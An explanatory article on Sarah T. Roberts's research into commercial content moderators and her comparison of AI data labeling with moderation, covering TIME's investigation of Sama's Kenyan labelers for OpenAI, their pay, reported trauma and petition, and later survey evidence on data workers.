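# Sarah T. Roberts on the hidden data workers behind generative AI

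## Roberts's research on content moderators and its link to data labeling

Sarah T. Roberts, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), studies content moderators, the people paid to review what users post on social media. She began that research in 2010, twelve years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Her work is relevant to generative AI because chatbot developers also pay data workers to read, tag and rank text, some of it violent or abusive, and train their models on the results. The term "data workers" covers anyone paid to produce, label, rank or check the data used to train or test AI systems. After TIME reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers had labeled toxic text for OpenAI, Roberts called data labeling "content moderation before the fact".

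Roberts holds posts in gender studies, information studies and labor studies, according to her UCLA faculty profile, *Sarah T. Roberts*, and co-founded the university's Center for Critical Internet Inquiry. In October 2026, UCLA's *Midterms, AI and the battle for digital control* introduced her as president of the Association of Internet Researchers. Her best-known work is the book *Behind the Screen: Content Moderation in the Shadows of Social Media* (2019), which followed a 2014 dissertation with the same main title. Both works predate her time as a staff researcher at Twitter in 2022, so they rest mainly on what workers and managers were willing to tell an outsider.

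### The basic terms

Roberts coined the term commercial content moderation to distinguish paid work from the volunteer moderation long practiced in online communities. In *Behind the Screen*, Roberts (2014) defined it as "the organized practice of screening user-generated content" on websites and social media. Moderators may screen a post before it appears or after, often because another user has flagged it. They often work for outsourcing firms, which supply their labor to technology companies under contract.

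Data labeling means attaching categories or judgments to text, images or video so that a machine-learning system can learn from them. Hendrix (2026) writes in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* that systems that flag hateful posts are trained on data that people labeled.

Such a system is often a toxicity classifier, a model that estimates how likely a passage is to be harmful, usually as a score between 0 and 1. During training, software adjusts the model to bring its scores closer to the labels people gave. The developer then picks a cutoff score. A lower cutoff catches more harmful text but also more harmless text. Developers use these classifiers to clean a chatbot's training data or to block harmful output.

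In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank two or more answers from a model instead of assigning them to categories. The developer uses many such rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, and equal scores mean a 50 percent chance. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores.

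### One passage in three jobs

Suppose someone writes a paragraph urging readers to burn down the homes of an ethnic minority in a named town.

On a social media platform, a user sees the paragraph and reports it. It goes into a queue, where a moderator reads it, checks it against the platform's rules on threats and deletes it. By then, some people have already read it. The decision applies only to that post, so if somebody posts a reworded version the next day, a moderator may have to read that too.

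In a labeling project, the same paragraph arrives in a batch with hundreds of others, and nobody is waiting for a post to be removed. The labeler reads the paragraph, consults the project's definitions and tags it as hate speech and incitement to violence. A developer combines the tags with thousands of others to train a toxicity classifier, so the labeler's judgment affects text that the labeler will never see. Any mistake affects that text too, though other people's labels dilute it.

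For reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a tester pastes the threatening paragraph into a chatbot and asks for a longer version to print as a leaflet. The model produces two answers, a finished leaflet and a refusal with an explanation. A rater reads the original threat and both answers, including the machine-written extension of the threat, and ranks the refusal higher.

Each job requires a person to read the paragraph and judge it against someone else's rules. But rating covers much more than harmful text. A writer for The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, described learning to score answers for accuracy, instruction following and writing style as well as safety, after a recruiter sought postgraduates. The onboarding paid US$350 for seven or eight hours. Some of the material comes from real conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents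 that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, including sensitive personal ones, to improve OpenAI's models.

Even when content moderators and data labelers do the same task, their pay, secrecy and psychological strain may differ, so comparing them requires evidence about each group. Roberts's dissertation was, to her knowledge, the first academic study to collect empirical evidence about moderators.

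### The interviews

Roberts's research began in the summer of 2010, when she was a doctoral student in Illinois and read a New York Times article about Caleris, a call-center company in rural Iowa whose hourly employees screened uploads for large websites. At a similar firm, workers earned $8 to $12 an hour for clicking through pages of 300 images each and flagging the pornographic, violent or illegal ones. Roberts asked friends and professors, many of them internet scholars, about the job. Only the few who had seen the same article had heard of it.

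Roberts struggled to find moderators to interview. She put up flyers in the Iowa communities she was targeting and talked to local librarians, but no one volunteered. She suspected that employers had warned their staff against talking after the press coverage. She then turned to personal contacts, referrals between workers and cold emails. Between June 2012 and January 2013, she interviewed seven people connected with three companies, whose names she disguised.

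Three of the seven participants were current or former contract workers at "MegaTech", a major social media firm in Silicon Valley. Two worked for "OnlineExperts", a small Canadian moderation company with staff around the world. One was its chief operating officer, a former moderator, and the other was a moderator in Scotland who screened almost entirely for North American clients. The remaining two came from "Diginews", a news site on the US East Coast, where one had reviewed readers' comments and the other had been an executive. Because two of the seven spoke mainly as managers, the sample provides less evidence about how daily moderation affects people than its size suggests.

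Roberts worked from a list of 13 open-ended questions about hiring, training, the typical workday and how the job made people feel, and let the conversations move beyond them. She then coded the transcripts for recurring themes, following grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from the data instead of testing one chosen in advance. She avoided asking interviewees about the worst thing they had seen, because the question might do harm and journalists were already asking it.

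She also read the moderation companies' advertising closely. Caleris sold its services with the slogan "Outsource to Iowa, not India", while firms in the Philippines promoted workers who knew American English and popular culture, and offered teams they called "virtual captives". Roberts concluded that these companies were selling their workers' cultural knowledge along with their time. She could study the advertising without anyone agreeing to an interview, but it shows only how the firms wanted clients to see them.

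Both sources showed an industry spread across in-house teams, small specialist firms, call centers and online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where clients pay by the piece for tiny tasks. Even the MegaTech interviewees, who worked in-house, were on contracts. Roberts found that the work was often low in status and pay, even though moderators had to know the law, the platform's rules, the language of a post and the tastes of an audience that might live on another continent. Employers treated moderation as brand protection and kept it secret. Several interviewees broke non-disclosure agreements and risked losing their jobs by speaking to Roberts.

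In her dissertation, Roberts described moderators' tasks as ranging from mind-numbing repetition to exposure that could be "at worst, psychologically damaging". Some interviewees told her the job did them no real harm, but then recounted episodes in which, as she saw it, the work was plainly affecting them. This is a reason to distrust a survey that only asks moderators whether they are fine. It also means that part of the evidence for harm is Roberts's interpretation of what her interviewees said.

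Seven interviews can show that a practice exists, how it works step by step and what kinds of trouble it can cause, but not what share of moderators develop a disorder. Without a comparison group, they also cannot show that moderation causes more distress than other poorly paid work. The direction of any selection bias is unclear, since people with a grievance may be more willing to talk, while the most badly affected may have left the industry or be unwilling to revisit it. The moderator in Scotland came from a list supplied by the company's chief operating officer, a method unlikely to favor discontented workers. Roberts could not establish the size of the workforce either, and industry executives told her that they could not estimate it themselves.

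Roberts acknowledged the largest gap in her original research, which was that all the interviewees were Western and English-speaking, most of them in North America, and none worked in the overseas call centers or piecework markets that she had identified as part of the industry. She planned to go to the Philippines next, and did so for her book, *Behind the screen* (Roberts, 2019), which has a chapter on Manila called "Modern Heroes". Just Tech, a site of the Social Science Research Council, describes interviews from Silicon Valley to the Philippines, at small firms and major platforms. The wider range makes it much less likely that the original findings were peculiar to three North American workplaces, though the interviews are still not a statistical sample.

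In *Abuse*, a book chapter on automated image removal, Roberts (2021) wrote that every moderator she had spoken to in nine years of research had encountered child sexual exploitation material on the job. Because there were no exceptions, this finding depends less on who agreed to be interviewed than an average would. However, it does not show how much lasting damage the exposure does.

Researchers who study data workers have the same difficulty getting access. For *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, Posada (2026) interviewed 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela, and analyzed web traffic and the instructions that labelers received. Researchers can use such records to check some of what people say about their work, but Roberts had no equivalent from inside the moderation companies.

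### The link to AI before ChatGPT

In 2014 Roberts described software as playing a minor part in content moderation. It could search comments for banned words, estimate how much of an image was bare skin and match copyrighted material. Most other decisions needed a person, because using software to recognize what an image showed was still too difficult and expensive at the volume platforms handled.

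In The Verge's July 2019 interview *Why AI can’t fix content moderation*, the editor Nilay Patel asked Roberts whether she had seen attempts to automate moderation. She answered that moderators' work had looked to her like a decision tree since 2010: if a certain thing is present, do this; if not, go to the next rule. Work that follows such rules lends itself to automation. She then pointed to "entirely new pockets of what I consider to be commercial content moderation work", sometimes under another name. These workers spent all their working hours on datasets instead of live posts. Their employers recorded each decision and fed it into a machine-learning system, hoping to reproduce it and eventually do without the workers.

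This is data labeling, and Roberts was counting it as moderation more than three years before the Kenyan project became public. With the words "what I consider to be," she was proposing a classification based on what the workers did. She did not support it with separate interviews with labelers. The publisher's description of *Behind the Screen* (Roberts, 2019) makes the same connection, listing training AI systems among the tasks of more than 100,000 commercial moderators.

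In the interview, Roberts also predicted that moderation would remain a hybrid of people and software. She said that industry insiders who spoke candidly could not imagine removing people altogether, and she agreed, because users would keep trying to defeat the software, new situations would keep arising, and someone had to supply the judgments for training. She also noted that hiring had gone up. Facebook was publishing figures at the time that seemed to point the other way, but its figures of this type give the share of *removed* posts that the company found before a user reported them, so they exclude harmful posts that nobody caught. Mind Matters' *Will AI Take Over Content Moderation?* (2022) set her view beside the company's 2019 claim that its AI caught 99.9 percent of spam and 99.3 percent of terrorist propaganda.

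The chapter "Abuse" explains where automation did succeed. The computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA after a 2008 meeting with Microsoft and a US child-protection organization. The tool computes a numerical fingerprint, or hash, for each image in a database of known child abuse material and compares these with the hash of every new upload. It can find a match even if someone has edited or compressed the picture. Roberts cites Farid's figures for 2016, when PhotoDNA had a database of about 80,000 images and led to the removal of more than ten million, without a single disputed removal. It also spared moderators from looking at those images again.

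A new picture has no fingerprint in the database, so a person has to recognize it first. Roberts wrote that moderators remained the front line for such material, for both technical and economic reasons. Most posts combine images, symbols and references in new ways, and it was still cheaper to have a person look at them.

Roberts does not extend the argument to text classifiers or chatbots, but the limit she describes helps explain why companies hire labelers. A matching tool only recognizes copies, while a toxicity classifier can score a threatening paragraph that no one has posted before. It can do this because people have read and tagged many similar paragraphs.

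Two more publications described the link before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. *Unboxing AI* (Wahal, 2021) includes a conversation with Roberts that opens with the link between commercial content moderation and artificial intelligence. Her chapter "Your AI Is a Human" appeared in March 2021 in *Your Computer Is on Fire* (Mullaney, Peters and colleagues, 2021). In the book's introduction, Thomas Mullaney insists that the chapter titles are declarations of fact, not ways of seeing. Read that literally, Roberts's title is an overstatement, because a trained classifier runs without anyone reading each item. The title does fit the process she had described to The Verge if it means that the classifier's judgments come from people.

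Her technical argument is now dated. Language models can read an unfamiliar post and apply a written policy to it, which neither keyword filters nor image matching could do. Wihbey (2025), in a piece adapted from his book *Governing Babel*, wrote that generative AI was beginning to understand language well enough to work at the scale of the platforms, though it was still flawed. The same year, Bloomberg Law published *AI Is Replacing Online Moderators, But It's Bad at the Job* (2025). Her prediction that people would remain in the loop has held up better. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI still had thousands of contractors improving its models in September 2026, and that several had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

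## What the 2023 investigation of Kenyan workers for OpenAI found

The labeling project that Roberts commented on in January 2023 ran in Nairobi from November 2021 to March 2022 and ended eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The employer was Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm that also labeled data for Google, Meta and Microsoft and marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company.

Most of what the public knows about the project comes from Billy Perrigo, a correspondent for TIME. His article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents from Sama and OpenAI, including payslips, and on interviews with four Sama employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. Perrigo said in an interview with CJR, *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023), that the lead came from an earlier story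 about Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

The documents support Perrigo's figures for pay and prices. The evidence of psychological harm is weaker because it comes from four of about three dozen workers, and it has the same risk of selection bias as Roberts's interviews.

### How the labels became a filter

GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, was trained on hundreds of billions of words of internet text and sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist remarks. Perrigo wrote that even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean that text by hand. OpenAI decided to build a toxicity classifier, which required labeled examples.

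OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of them graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture, suicide and murder. Sama split the workers into three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Junior labelers, called agents, read and labeled each passage, and senior quality analysts checked their work. OpenAI trained its classifier on the results. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to TIME that the Kenyan workers had contributed to a detector later built into ChatGPT, and to efforts to remove toxic text from training data.

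Some passages did not fit the categories. In March 2022 a worker read a story about a rape in which the victim later seemed to take part willingly, and she asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contains no reply.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives OpenAI's account of a classifier of this kind. The classifier covers sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with subcategories for severity. OpenAI regularly reviewed cases on which its auditors and the outside annotators disagreed, then rewrote the instructions. Perrigo does not connect Sama to this model, so the paper is better evidence of OpenAI's general method than of events in Nairobi.

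The way OpenAI selects text for labeling affects how much harmful text annotators have to read. Such text is rare in ordinary use. Hateful threats made up 0.017 percent of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled, so annotators labeling random prompts would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. OpenAI therefore used an early version of the classifier to score a large pool of text, then sent annotators the passages that scored as probably harmful or most uncertain, along with some random ones. In a test by Markov and colleagues, about 40 percent of the passages selected this way received at least one harmful label, compared with 3.4 percent of a random sample. OpenAI gets a better classifier from the same number of labels, but annotators see harmful text about twelve times as often.

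The Kenyan workers' job ended before ChatGPT was released, so they could not have graded the released chatbot's answers. Later accounts often suggest that they did by saying they "trained ChatGPT". Ranking answers for RLHF was a separate job. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used such rankings to train InstructGPT, whose training method the company later adapted for ChatGPT. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company, after a screening test that included spotting harmful answers.

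These contractors wrote sample answers and ranked four to nine of the model's answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs for training the reward model. Most of the prompts were requests for everyday things such as a story or a list of ideas, though some involved sensitive subjects. The contractors' rankings changed how the chatbot answered, while Sama's labels were used to train a second model to recognize text that should be blocked or removed. The paper does not establish who ranked answers for ChatGPT.

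### Pay and workload

Perrigo reported that agents, who made up most of the three teams, earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings (about $170) a month. They also received about $70 a month because the material was explicit, and commission if they met targets for speed and accuracy. The table converts the hourly figures into a week of five nine-hour shifts.

| | Per hour | Per 45-hour week |
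|---|---|---|
| Agent's take-home pay, according to Perrigo | $1.32 to $1.44 | $59.40 to $64.80 |
| Quality analyst's maximum take-home pay, according to Perrigo | $2.00 | $90.00 |
| Take-home pay on the project, according to Sama | $1.46 to $3.74 | $65.70 to $168.30 |
| Minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi | $1.52 | $68.40 |
| OpenAI's payment to Sama for each worker | $12.50 | $562.50 |

Sama would not say which jobs paid close to $3.74. It said the $12.50 had to cover buildings, equipment, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders as well as the agents' wages. That is a fair objection to treating the whole difference as profit, but nobody can tell how much was profit without Sama's accounts.

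The two sides disagree more sharply about workload. Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which leaves about two to three and a half minutes for each. Sama put the number at 70, which would allow nearly eight minutes each. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and most people need around four minutes just to read 1,000 words. At the higher quota, workers must have had mostly short passages or skimmed the long ones.

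The contract figures allow a rough check on how many passages workers labeled per shift. OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total but did not pay the full amount because Sama ended them early. OpenAI put their value at about $150,000. At $12.50 an hour, that paid for 12,000 hours, or between seven and eight full-time weeks for each of 36 people. At Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift, they would have labeled about 93,000 passages, and at the workers' figure of 150 to 250, between 200,000 and 333,000. Perrigo's "tens of thousands" fits Sama's number better as an average. But the workers may still have described their targets accurately, because some of those hours went to checking, several people may have labeled the same passage, and managers can demand more than workers deliver.

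Defenders of the pay compared it with other incomes in Kenya. The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, calculated that the lowest-paid labelers would earn about $2,851 a year, against a national average of $1,979. Sama told Quartz in a statement, which Condia quoted, that it paid $210 to $323 a month, more than double the minimum wage and well above a living wage.

Kenya has no universal minimum wage, so "double the minimum" depends on the occupation chosen. For a receptionist in Nairobi, the legal minimum was higher than an agent's take-home pay, even with every target met. Legal minimums are normally pre-tax figures, so this comparison somewhat overstates the gap. Sama's two statements also differ. Over 20 nine-hour shifts, $210 to $323 a month is $1.17 to $1.79 an hour, which overlaps with the range Sama gave TIME but starts and ends lower. Perhaps the statements covered different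 jobs or counted bonuses differently.

The national average is also a weak defense because it doesn't establish that $70 a month was enough compensation for reading descriptions of child abuse all day, or that the workers had the support they needed. It can show that the job paid better than many others in Kenya, and the workers themselves valued the money.

### Counseling and responsibility

All four employees told Perrigo that the work had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. They were entitled to see "wellness" counselors, but all four said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to be productive. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama said it was "incorrect" that workers had only group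 sessions. It said licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups.

The workers complained largely that quotas limited what they could use during a shift, which could be true even if they were entitled to everything Sama described in its reply. Attendance records would help settle the matter.

OpenAI told TIME that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that Sama offered individual counseling, limited workers' exposure to explicit content, and let them refuse tasks without penalty. OpenAI did not explain how it had checked any of this.

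### How the project ended

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI to collect sexual and violent images. Perrigo found no sign that this work was connected to ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not say what the images were for. According to a billing document, Sama delivered 1,400 images and received $787.50, about 56 cents per image. The document listed some under "C4", OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse, and others under codes for rape, bestiality and graphic death.

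Sama said its agreement did not mention illegal content and that OpenAI added instructions about "some illegal categories" after the work began. Its East African staff objected, and Sama ended the pilot, gave notice that it would cancel all its other OpenAI projects, and dismissed the employees who had accepted the request without proper review. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted C4 material and had not opened the files, so it could not confirm what they contained.

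Managers gave the four employees a different explanation, which was bad publicity. On February 14, TIME published Perrigo's story about Sama's work for Facebook. Three days later, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the firm would be "winding down the OpenAI work". The image pilot took place the same month, and either it or the publicity could have been reason enough to end the work. Sama moved most of the labelers to lower-paid work without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they wanted to spare staff disturbing content, the labelers replied that the job was how they provided for their families.

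### The named workers and their petition

In July 2023 four former workers, Richard Mathenge, Mophat Okinyi, Alex Kairu and Bill Mulinya, made similar complaints in a petition to Kenya's National Assembly on behalf of the moderation team. According to *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* (Musau, 2023), they wrote that their temporary contracts had not adequately described the job. They said the work had left them with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), depression, anxiety, insomnia and other conditions, and that Sama had sent them home when the project ended although they were already ill.

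Rowe reported in The Guardian that images still came into Okinyi's mind when he was alone or about to fall asleep (*‘It’s destroyed me completely’*, 2023). Perrigo told CJR that he had not understood how text could be traumatic in the way that pictures and videos are until a source explained that after weeks of reading "it seeps into your brain". Mathenge has since made a documentary about conditions at Sama and the union that moderators formed in 2023 (*Data Workers Organizing*).

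Named witnesses' accounts are more useful than anonymous ones because the witnesses can be questioned and contradicted in public. Some of the petitioners may have been among Perrigo's sources, however, so they are not necessarily additional witnesses. The petitioners say the workers had no psychosocial support during the project, whereas the employees in TIME described counseling that was rare and poor. The diagnoses are the petitioners' own claims and are not backed by a clinical study.

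The petitioners asked parliament to investigate Sama and similar firms, examine the Ministry of Labour's role and withdraw the licenses of companies that exploited young Kenyans. They also wanted the law to recognize exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard. This request to lawmakers was separate from the lawsuits over Sama's work for Meta, despite the word "sue" in the title of Privacy International's *Kenyan content moderators sue over working conditions*.

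In ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*, OpenAI said that this was "challenging work" and that it had its own ethical and wellness standards for annotators, but it did not address the petitioners' medical claims. Although OpenAI had earlier said that mental health care was Sama's responsibility, a company that sets standards for its suppliers can reasonably be asked whether they met them. Sama said in The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions* that it "did not complete its pilot project with OpenAI". It did not mention the text labels it had been delivering until March 2022.

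The petition's outcome is unknown. None of the 87 entries in the National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2025* (2025) concerns OpenAI, Sama or data labeling, though the tracker includes other petitions from the same summer, among them one to ban TikTok. But its numbering for 2023 has gaps, so the lack of an entry does not prove that parliament never took up the complaint. Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama is closing down, so an inquiry would now have difficulty questioning one of the two companies.

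### What one project can show about the industry

The documents and OpenAI's confirmation establish that a leading AI company bought this kind of labor, and the contracts give the price. The evidence also shows that work on making a chatbot safer can expose other people to harm, but not how often this happens. Perrigo found the project because he was already investigating Sama over another client, so he may have found a worse employer than average. He told CJR that Sama was the only outsourcing firm known to have done this work for ChatGPT.

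An independent assessment suggests that the problems at Sama went beyond the OpenAI contract. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates employers against minimum standards, examined the firm's East African sites at Sama's invitation in 2023 and initially gave it no points. Sama then supplied more evidence for a follow-up assessment. The initial score may therefore partly reflect missing evidence, and it applies only to Sama.

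Reports from elsewhere describe different problems. According to CJR, The Washington Post interviewed 36 current and former Scale AI freelancers in the Philippines and found that the company often delayed or canceled their payments. People who rated answers from Google's Bard chatbot through contractors earned as little as $14 an hour, roughly ten times an agent's take-home pay at Sama, according to Chang. They complained of tight deadlines and of having to judge medical answers without the necessary knowledge. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Kenyan data workers were still underpaid four years after the OpenAI project ended. Low pay in Kenya thus extends beyond one contract, but the trauma Sama's workers described may be concentrated in projects that deal with abusive material. OpenAI does not name its outsourcing firms, so outsiders can't easily find out whether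 another supplier handled the same material better.

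## Roberts's comparison of labeling with moderation, and how it has held up

Roberts compared labeling with moderation on March 21, 2023, two months after TIME's investigation, in Marketplace's *The human labor behind AI chatbots and other smart tools* (2023), an interview with the journalist Meghan McCarty Carino. She said developers collect training text from huge parts of the open internet, including the worst of it, and need people to pick out what they don't want their products to repeat. Roberts acknowledged that the aim is to build models that remove such material automatically, but she said the process "always starts and ends with human engagement".

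In her account, companies organize this work the way they had already organized moderation. Outside firms supply large pools of labor, often far from the engineers, and pay people little to read upsetting material. Roberts said companies "could have really chosen any model" for setting up the work and treating the workers, and she did not think the technology required this one.

Roberts then said that industry figures had told her for years that her concern for moderators was reasonable but would soon be out of date, because AI would do the job. She said the number of people doing "work like this" was instead growing "at an exponential pace". She called data labeling "content moderation before the fact", both in practice and in "the material conditions of the work". Finally, she argued that if companies leave the workers out of the story, the public cannot appreciate their labor or understand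 the limits of the tools.

Roberts returned to the subject two years later in *The Hidden Humans Behind Artificial Intelligence, and the Sociopathology of Elon Musk*, a March 9, 2025 episode of the podcast Speaking Out of Place. In a written summary, the host mentions poorly paid workers who go through masses of images, words and data "before they get fed into the machine". The wording is the host's, but it places the work at the same point in the process as Roberts had.

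### Shared workers and employers

The best evidence that labelers and moderators belong to one workforce comes from Africa. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) combined desk research on employers with an anonymous online questionnaire. Five of the eight authors lead the African Content Moderators Union, and two of them, Richard Mathenge and Mophat Okinyi, had signed the 2023 petition to Kenya's parliament. The union helped write the questions and sent the link to its network.

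The team identified 17 firms that supply moderation or labeling. Ten of them operate in Africa, across 43 of the continent's 55 countries. Of the 81 people who answered the questionnaire, 78 were moderators, and 18 of those had also labeled data. The other three had worked only as labelers. Union members added that some people with contracts as customer service representatives do labeling, moderation and customer support in the same job.

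Workers also move from one kind of job to the next. Milagros Miceli, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, says in *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?* (Perrigo, 2025) that people who once moderated content and then labeled data now check whether AI models work as planned.

Moderation also supplies training data. Perrigo writes that material removed by Meta's contractors in Kenya was later used in attempts to automate their job. Some researchers cited by Pidoux and colleagues still think moderation goes beyond labeling, because moderators keep meeting situations that the guidelines did not foresee. But the worker in Nairobi who asked OpenAI how to classify the story about a rape faced such a situation too, so the two kinds of work seem to differ only in degree.

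### Pay and contracts

The questionnaire results fit what Roberts said about working conditions. Of the 58 people who answered the question on pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less. The paper's count of 42 leaves out five people who earned under $100. Pidoux and colleagues compare this with average earnings in Kenya of $590 a month. That figure is more than three times the national average that The Post Millennial used to defend Sama's pay, probably because the first measures employees' earnings and the second measures income per person.

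Of 63 people, 49 had a contract of a year or less, or none at all. Of the 62 who gave their actual hours, 38 worked more than eight a day, although only 27 of 61 had agreed to such hours. The think tank Brookings makes the much stronger claim that days of up to 20 hours are "not uncommon" in Africa and parts of Asia. The questionnaire's top category was "more than 8 hours", so its results can neither confirm nor refute this.

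Of the 68 people in the sample who named an employer, 48 had worked for Sama, and 62 of the 66 who gave a location were in Kenya. Most were out of work, which may have made them freer to talk or angrier. More importantly for Roberts's comparison, the paper does not separate the 21 people who had labeled data from the rest. It is good evidence about former moderators in Nairobi, some of whom also labeled, but weak evidence about labelers as a group.

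For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Communications Workers of America, a union, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent were paid for that time. At the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours of waiting a week lower the real rate to about $13.60 an hour, and eight lower it to about $11.80. Only 23 percent had health insurance through their employer.

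The union campaigns for these workers, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The wage is about ten times what Sama's agents took home, so "low pay" means different things in the two countries. But the American and Kenyan workers both have an intermediary between them and the technology company, little job security, and agreements that discourage them from talking about their work. In the African questionnaire, 42 of 63 people complained of strict confidentiality agreements.

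Posada studied platforms that pay by the task, so his interviewees often had no outsourcing firm managing them. He describes a Venezuelan couple and their two children who lost their income during the pandemic and turned to two such platforms, Hive and Remotasks. The 13-year-old son started first, on an old school computer, and eventually earned 18 cents. On their best day, in December 2020, the family earned $20. By the summer of 2021, they could no longer earn the $5 a week they needed to withdraw money from Hive. Posada opens his book with this family as an illustration, so the amounts are not averages, and they predate ChatGPT. They show that labeling can pay even less than it did at Sama, and without a fixed wage.

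### How much of the work is disturbing

Roberts's comparison is weaker when it comes to what the workers see. The children in the same family labeled pictures of roads, their mother identified supermarket products, and their father labeled items in warehouses. Moderators see very different things. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, interviewed Lynda Ouazar, who worked for TikTok for three years and listed what moderators see: pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse.

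Marketplace printed a counterexample directly below its interview with Roberts, from a labeling center in China where both the material and the pay were unlike what she described. Workers there tagged bicycles, pedestrians and strollers for a self-driving car project. One of them earned roughly $11,000 a year plus commission, twice the average in his province.

Roberts's comparison works for Sama's text project because OpenAI needed examples of abuse. It is unknown how much labeling involves such material, and workers' stress alone is a poor measure of it. In the African questionnaire, 54 of 63 people reported high emotional stress, but a three-month contract may cause stress even for someone who never sees a violent image.

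Ranking chatbot answers is even less like moderation. Roberts spoke to Marketplace about removing unwanted material and did not discuss RLHF, but other people extended the comparison. The host of a later Marketplace episode said that the market for human feedback had "a lot of overlap" with outsourced moderation, and reminded listeners of the conversation with Roberts. In an article on the AI Now Institute's website, the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni credited human feedback with much of the improvement in language models. Luccioni and others argued that companies deliberately play it down, partly to hide its uglier side.

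The contractors whom Cox described in September 2026 do this kind of work for OpenAI. They pick a task from a dashboard, read a real user's prompt, summarize what the person wants, then rate and critique several ChatGPT answers. Under their instructions, answers should be helpful and accurate, in a clear and "appropriately warm" style. Some of the work is meant to make ChatGPT flatter people less. Contractors must escalate prompts that raise safety concerns, so they may well come across disturbing material, but finding it isn't the purpose of the job.

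Some chatbot workers do have to handle disturbing material. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from an Australian university, mentions an AI trainer who tested Meta's safety guardrails and spent "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile". Besides reading the replies, this trainer had to invent the harmful requests, which moderators do not normally have to do.

Pay varies just as much. The journalist Josh Dzieza told NPR Illinois (2023) that some Americans earned $30 an hour or more for reading chatbot responses, and that some people enjoyed the work. Developers have since looked for more specialists. Rutgers describes a 2026 study by Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol of what they call the "expert data gig economy", the firms that collect data from experts. According to Hendrix, Posada argues that gig-style terms are spreading even to doctors and lawyers. A specialist can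 earn a good hourly rate with no assurance of work next month, so part of what Roberts said about conditions may apply to people who never read anything upsetting.

### Whether AI has expanded the work

A workforce grows exponentially if it grows by the same percentage in each period. Roberts gave no headcounts to support the claim, and the available ones do not establish it. Kelley (2026), in *Everything in Moderation*, cites a 2014 estimate of more than 100,000 moderators worldwide. The publisher of *Behind the Screen* gave the same round number in 2019. Facebook announced in 2018 that it would roughly triple its safety and security team to about 30,000 people, but that was only one expansion at one company.

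The African map also lists 410,000 employees for Teleperformance Nigeria and more than three million for a firm called Africashore, which cannot plausibly be counts of data workers in Africa. Marketplace quoted an estimate that the labeling market was worth over $2.2 billion in 2022, but one year's market value is not enough to calculate a growth rate or the number of people employed.

The technology also gives reason for doubt, because a trained toxicity classifier can score any amount of similar text without more labels. New languages and categories of harm require more labels, but the number of labelers does not have to grow in proportion to the amount of text.

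A looser version of the claim, that AI was creating more low-paid human work than it removed, was still defensible in mid-2025. The startup Mechanize had argued in an essay that developers now needed full-time experts rather than masses of cheap labels. Perrigo agreed that the big money had moved to experts. But Miceli told him that the workforce she studied was not shrinking, "Quite the opposite", and he reported that other low-paid tasks were booming in countries such as Kenya, the Philippines and India, though neither gave a count.

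Since then, the large platforms have been cutting moderation jobs. TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would lay off hundreds of moderators in London, Elton reported, and in July 2026 it announced plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety. In March 2026 Meta said it would use fewer outside moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The Irish broadcaster RTÉ quoted the company as saying that people would still review content, while AI took over work such as "repetitive reviews of graphic content".

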